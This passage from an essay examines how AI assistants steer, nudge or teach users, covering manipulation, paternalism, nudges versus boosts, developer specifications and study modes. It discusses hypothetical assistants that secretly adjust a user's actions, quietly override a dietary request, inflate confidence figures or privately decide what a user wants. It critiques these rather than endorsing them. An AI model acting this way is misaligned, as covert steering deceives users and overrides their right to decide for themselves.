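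They suggest that people judge such cases by what is at stake. Introducing a doctor to a new blood test seems reasonable, but leading a doctor to order costly or invasive tests that are less informative than the alternatives does not. The stakes affect how much a hidden choice matters, but they are a poor test of manipulation, because an assistant can trick a user over something trivial, or openly simplify a display in intensive care without tricking anyone.

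Two details of the same example make consent more doubtful. The doctor may follow the algorithm only because an insurer won't pay for other tests, so following it doesn't mean the doctor agrees to it. The doctor also remains accountable for the diagnosis, although the algorithm determines what evidence the doctor sees. Someone who has to answer for a decision has a strong claim to know what evidence was left out. The same is true of a judge whose software selects which parts of a defendant's record to examine.

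The manipulation argument applies best to advice shown with inflated confidence. A confidence figure of 80 per cent is false if the answer deserves 60. Readers can't tell, and most would presumably object. The method would probably also stop working if readers knew about it, because they could convert the 80 back to 60.

| Kind of help | Depends on a false belief | Hidden | User would object | Still works once disclosed |
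|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power steering | No | Partly | Rarely | Yes |
| Halved push | Yes | Yes | Depends on their aims | Yes, if they keep pushing 6 |
| Familiar test instead of a better one | Yes | The reason is | Probably, if it never ends | Mostly |
| Inflated confidence | It creates one | Yes | Probably | Probably not |

The last column may be the most useful to designers, because they can test whether help still works once users know about it but can only guess whether an uninformed user would object. Some steering does still work. *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (Loewenstein et al., 2015) found that a default influenced people's choices about end-of-life care even after the researchers had told them about it. In the conspiracy theory experiments by Costello and colleagues, warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. In cases like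 these, designers gain very little by keeping the steering secret.

Constant notices would be a nuisance, as a defender of steering could point out, but one agreement can cover many later corrections. Someone who buys a car with power steering doesn't have to approve every turn, and the cart's user could likewise agree once to have their pushes adjusted. But the agreement covers only what the user understood. A user who turned on a setting called "smooth ride" wouldn't know from the name that the assistant was working around their mistake.

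### Whether teaching is paternalistic

An assistant also overrules a user who asks for a result when it gives them a lesson instead. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015) that it can be paternalistic to make people decide something they would rather leave to others. By the same reasoning, it can be paternalistic for an assistant to withhold the number 3 until the user works it out, because the assistant is using its control over the answer to change the user for their own good. Even if the lesson would be good for them, the user may still be entitled to refuse it.

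Teaching also assumes that the teacher's view is correct. Every formula for teaching contains a target, such as the true response of a robot arm or the knowledge of an expert. Measurement can settle how a robot arm responds, but not how to raise children or what caused a war. If a designer picks a target for beliefs like these, the calculation counts every disagreement with it as an error.

Hidden steering has the same problem. Suppose a user asks for a week of raw meals because they believe cooking ruins food, and the assistant quietly adds a cooked dish each day. The assistant has acted on its own view of nutrition without giving the user a chance to argue, which they would have if it were teaching them. When a matter is disputed, it usually seems better for the assistant to do what the user asked and say where it disagrees.

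OpenAI has changed its position on how far its models should go in correcting people. Its *Model Spec* describes how it wants its models to behave, and the first version, presented in *Introducing the Model Spec*, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In one example, a user insists that the Earth is flat. The model gives the scientific view once, then tells the user that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* objected that if information changes someone's mind, that is good and no reason to hold back.

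By February 2025, when it published *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI wanted models to help users make their own best decisions. Models should clarify assumptions and offer criticism, but avoid steering users with an agenda. In August 2026, a further update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). The rules have moved from leaving beliefs alone towards correcting facts while leaving the decision to the user.

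### Nudges and boosts

Policy researchers debated a version of this before AI assistants existed. In *Nudge* (2008), Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed steering people towards choices that make them better off by their own standards, while leaving other options open. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff answered that policymakers were neglecting boosts. They don't think boosts are always better than nudges, and their work suggests when each makes sense.

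Nudges are more suitable when people lack the ability or motivation to learn. A pension default works even on people who never open the letter about it, whereas a boost does nothing for someone who ignores it. Boosts are safer when the designer doesn't know what people want, or when they want different things, because, unlike a default, a skill can serve many goals. Boosts are also better when the behaviour has to last or carry over to new situations. They are better too when people have reason to doubt the designer's motives, because a boost requires their cooperation and they can refuse it.

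Sunstein replied that the contrast is overstated, since many nudges, such as warnings, reminders and calorie labels, inform people. Sims and Müller (2019) went further in an article subtitled *A Distinction without a Normative Difference*, arguing that an intervention doesn't respect people's autonomy more just because it is a boost.

The critics seem right about this, since someone still has to choose which skill people should learn. The robot arm that secretly exaggerated its bias was meant to build competence, yet it hid more from people than an announced pension default does. But Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff make a good practical point that most boosts need people's attention and so can't easily be secret. Morally, it matters that people can see the help and turn it down, and boosts usually allow both without any special effort by the designer.

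Uncertainty about people's goals is a weaker reason to prefer boosts with AI assistants than with pension defaults, because a default covers thousands of people whose goals nobody has asked about, while an assistant can ask its user. Doubts about motives may be a stronger reason, since a company that sells access to an assistant may earn more from users who can't manage without it.

### What developers have promised

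Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document that describes the character and behaviour it wants them to have. This document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), accepts reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The constitution says the situation is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest.

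Claude's constitution also says that Claude should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude should voice its concerns and then try to fix it the user's way. If Claude notices other bugs, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. This is a sensible model for misconceptions too, because the assistant mentions the problem and the user decides what to do about it. The constitution describes manipulation as corrosive and moralising as disrespectful. It also says that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, that is a sign that something has gone wrong.

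In one of its examples, an airline that has built a product on Claude tells it not to discuss the weather, perhaps so that customers don't mistake Claude's remarks for a forecast of delays. If a customer asks about the weather, Claude should say that it can't discuss it, so the customer knows that something is being withheld. A medical display could likewise show that a test has been hidden.

OpenAI reorganised its rules in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists human agency among five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

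*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), includes OpenAI's warning that a model which "privately decides" what someone really wants is substituting its own judgement for theirs. The model may consider how a user would respond to facts they have overlooked. For example, it can tell someone who is about to send an angry email that they might regret it. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

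That rule counts against the most tempting defence of the secretly halved push, which is that the user would agree if someone explained it. The user might agree, but the assistant is only predicting this when it could ask. Anthropic's test of what a person would endorse on reflection also depends on a prediction, but its wording seems to give Claude more room to act on one.

Other parts of OpenAI's rules are harder to reconcile with open help. Mowshowitz reports that several new pages tell the model how to use what it knows about a user, and to do so silently or naturally where possible. An assistant that remembers a user's trouble with percentages could therefore switch to counts without mentioning it. Most people would be glad of that, but they might be less happy if the assistant also left out any fact it expected them to misread. An example covering such omissions would have been useful,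 since Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in difficult cases.

OpenAI's firmest commitments concern worse conduct. Its *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz found these red lines unchanged a year later. In March 2026, OpenAI also explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it doesn't want models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. A model that gave everyone lessons because it thought the public should be better educated would presumably break that rule.

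Both companies admit that their models don't always follow these documents. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant was undermining people's own judgement. Fewer than one in a thousand showed severe potential for this. However, users tended to rate conversations with this potential more favourably than others, so a good rating doesn't show that the user kept control of their own decisions.

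### Letting users choose

The obvious solution is to ask people which kind of help they want. In 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, Anthropic offered a learning mode in Claude, and Google introduced Guided Learning in Gemini. All three use questions and hints to lead users towards an answer, and each is off until the user turns it on.

Figures on how often people do so are hard to find, and evidence about what they prefer is indirect. Anthropic's 2025 report on university students classed nearly half of their conversations with Claude as direct requests for an answer or a finished piece of work, with little back-and-forth. In the better controlled fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, more than twice as many people used the chatbot mainly for answers as for hints.

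People may value instruction more in principle than in practice. In surveys that Sunstein published in 2016, Americans generally preferred nudges that inform people to those that work without conscious thought, but some switched when told that the second kind was much more effective. Neither preference is obviously the real one, since a student may want both to understand calculus and to finish quickly and go to bed.

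A person with a misconception faces a further difficulty, because they may not know there is anything to learn. Take the earlier figures, in which a demonstration of the cart takes 30 seconds and going without it is equivalent to losing 2 seconds a trip. If q is the probability that the user is mistaken, the lesson is worth taking when

q · 2 · (number of trips) > 30

After seeing one push of 6, the assistant puts q at 82 per cent, so it would recommend the lesson to anyone who expects to make more than about 18 trips. A user who sees only a 1 per cent chance that they are wrong would want the lesson only if they expected to make more than 1,500 trips, and a user who is certain they are right would never want it. Each is reasoning correctly from what they believe, so a button marked "teach me" will mostly attract people who already suspect they need it. Silent steering makes this worse by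 seeming to confirm the false belief.

The assistant can tell the user about the mistake before offering the choice: "This cart goes further than you expect. Should I adjust your pushes, or show you how it works?" This is fairer, but it isn't neutral, because learning that the belief is false is already part of the lesson. For the cart, the full explanation would hardly be longer than the question. For someone who misunderstands statistics, one sentence can reveal the problem, and the user can then choose whether to spend months studying. The offer therefore makes most sense when the lesson is long, since the assistant may as well just give a short one.

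Asking users every time would soon become tiresome, so most products will need a default. Defaults strongly influence what people choose. Automatic enrolment in a pension plan, for example, can sharply raise participation even though everyone is free to leave. If an assistant gives answers unless told otherwise, most users will probably get answers, so the developer will have made much of the choice for them. A reasonable default might be to do the task, mention any false belief that affected it, and offer to explain. In an emergency, the explanation could wait until afterwards.

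People who have said they want to learn need a different default, but they may later change their minds. A student might turn on study mode in the afternoon and demand the answer at midnight. At its launch, ChatGPT's study mode let students leave whenever they liked, which respects the later request but may defeat the purpose of the earlier one. An assistant could let students decide in advance how hard it should be to leave, for example by adding a ten-minute wait. A student who chose the wait would have agreed to it, unlike one whose school imposed it.

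Some of the people affected never get a choice. In the example from Noti and colleagues, the first patient can expect a less accurate diagnosis while the doctor learns. The doctor may have agreed to learn this way, and later patients will benefit. Hospitals have always trained doctors on real patients, usually with a senior colleague checking the result. An algorithm that arranges such lessons should have a similar check, because the patient hasn't agreed to a worse diagnosis to help the doctor learn.
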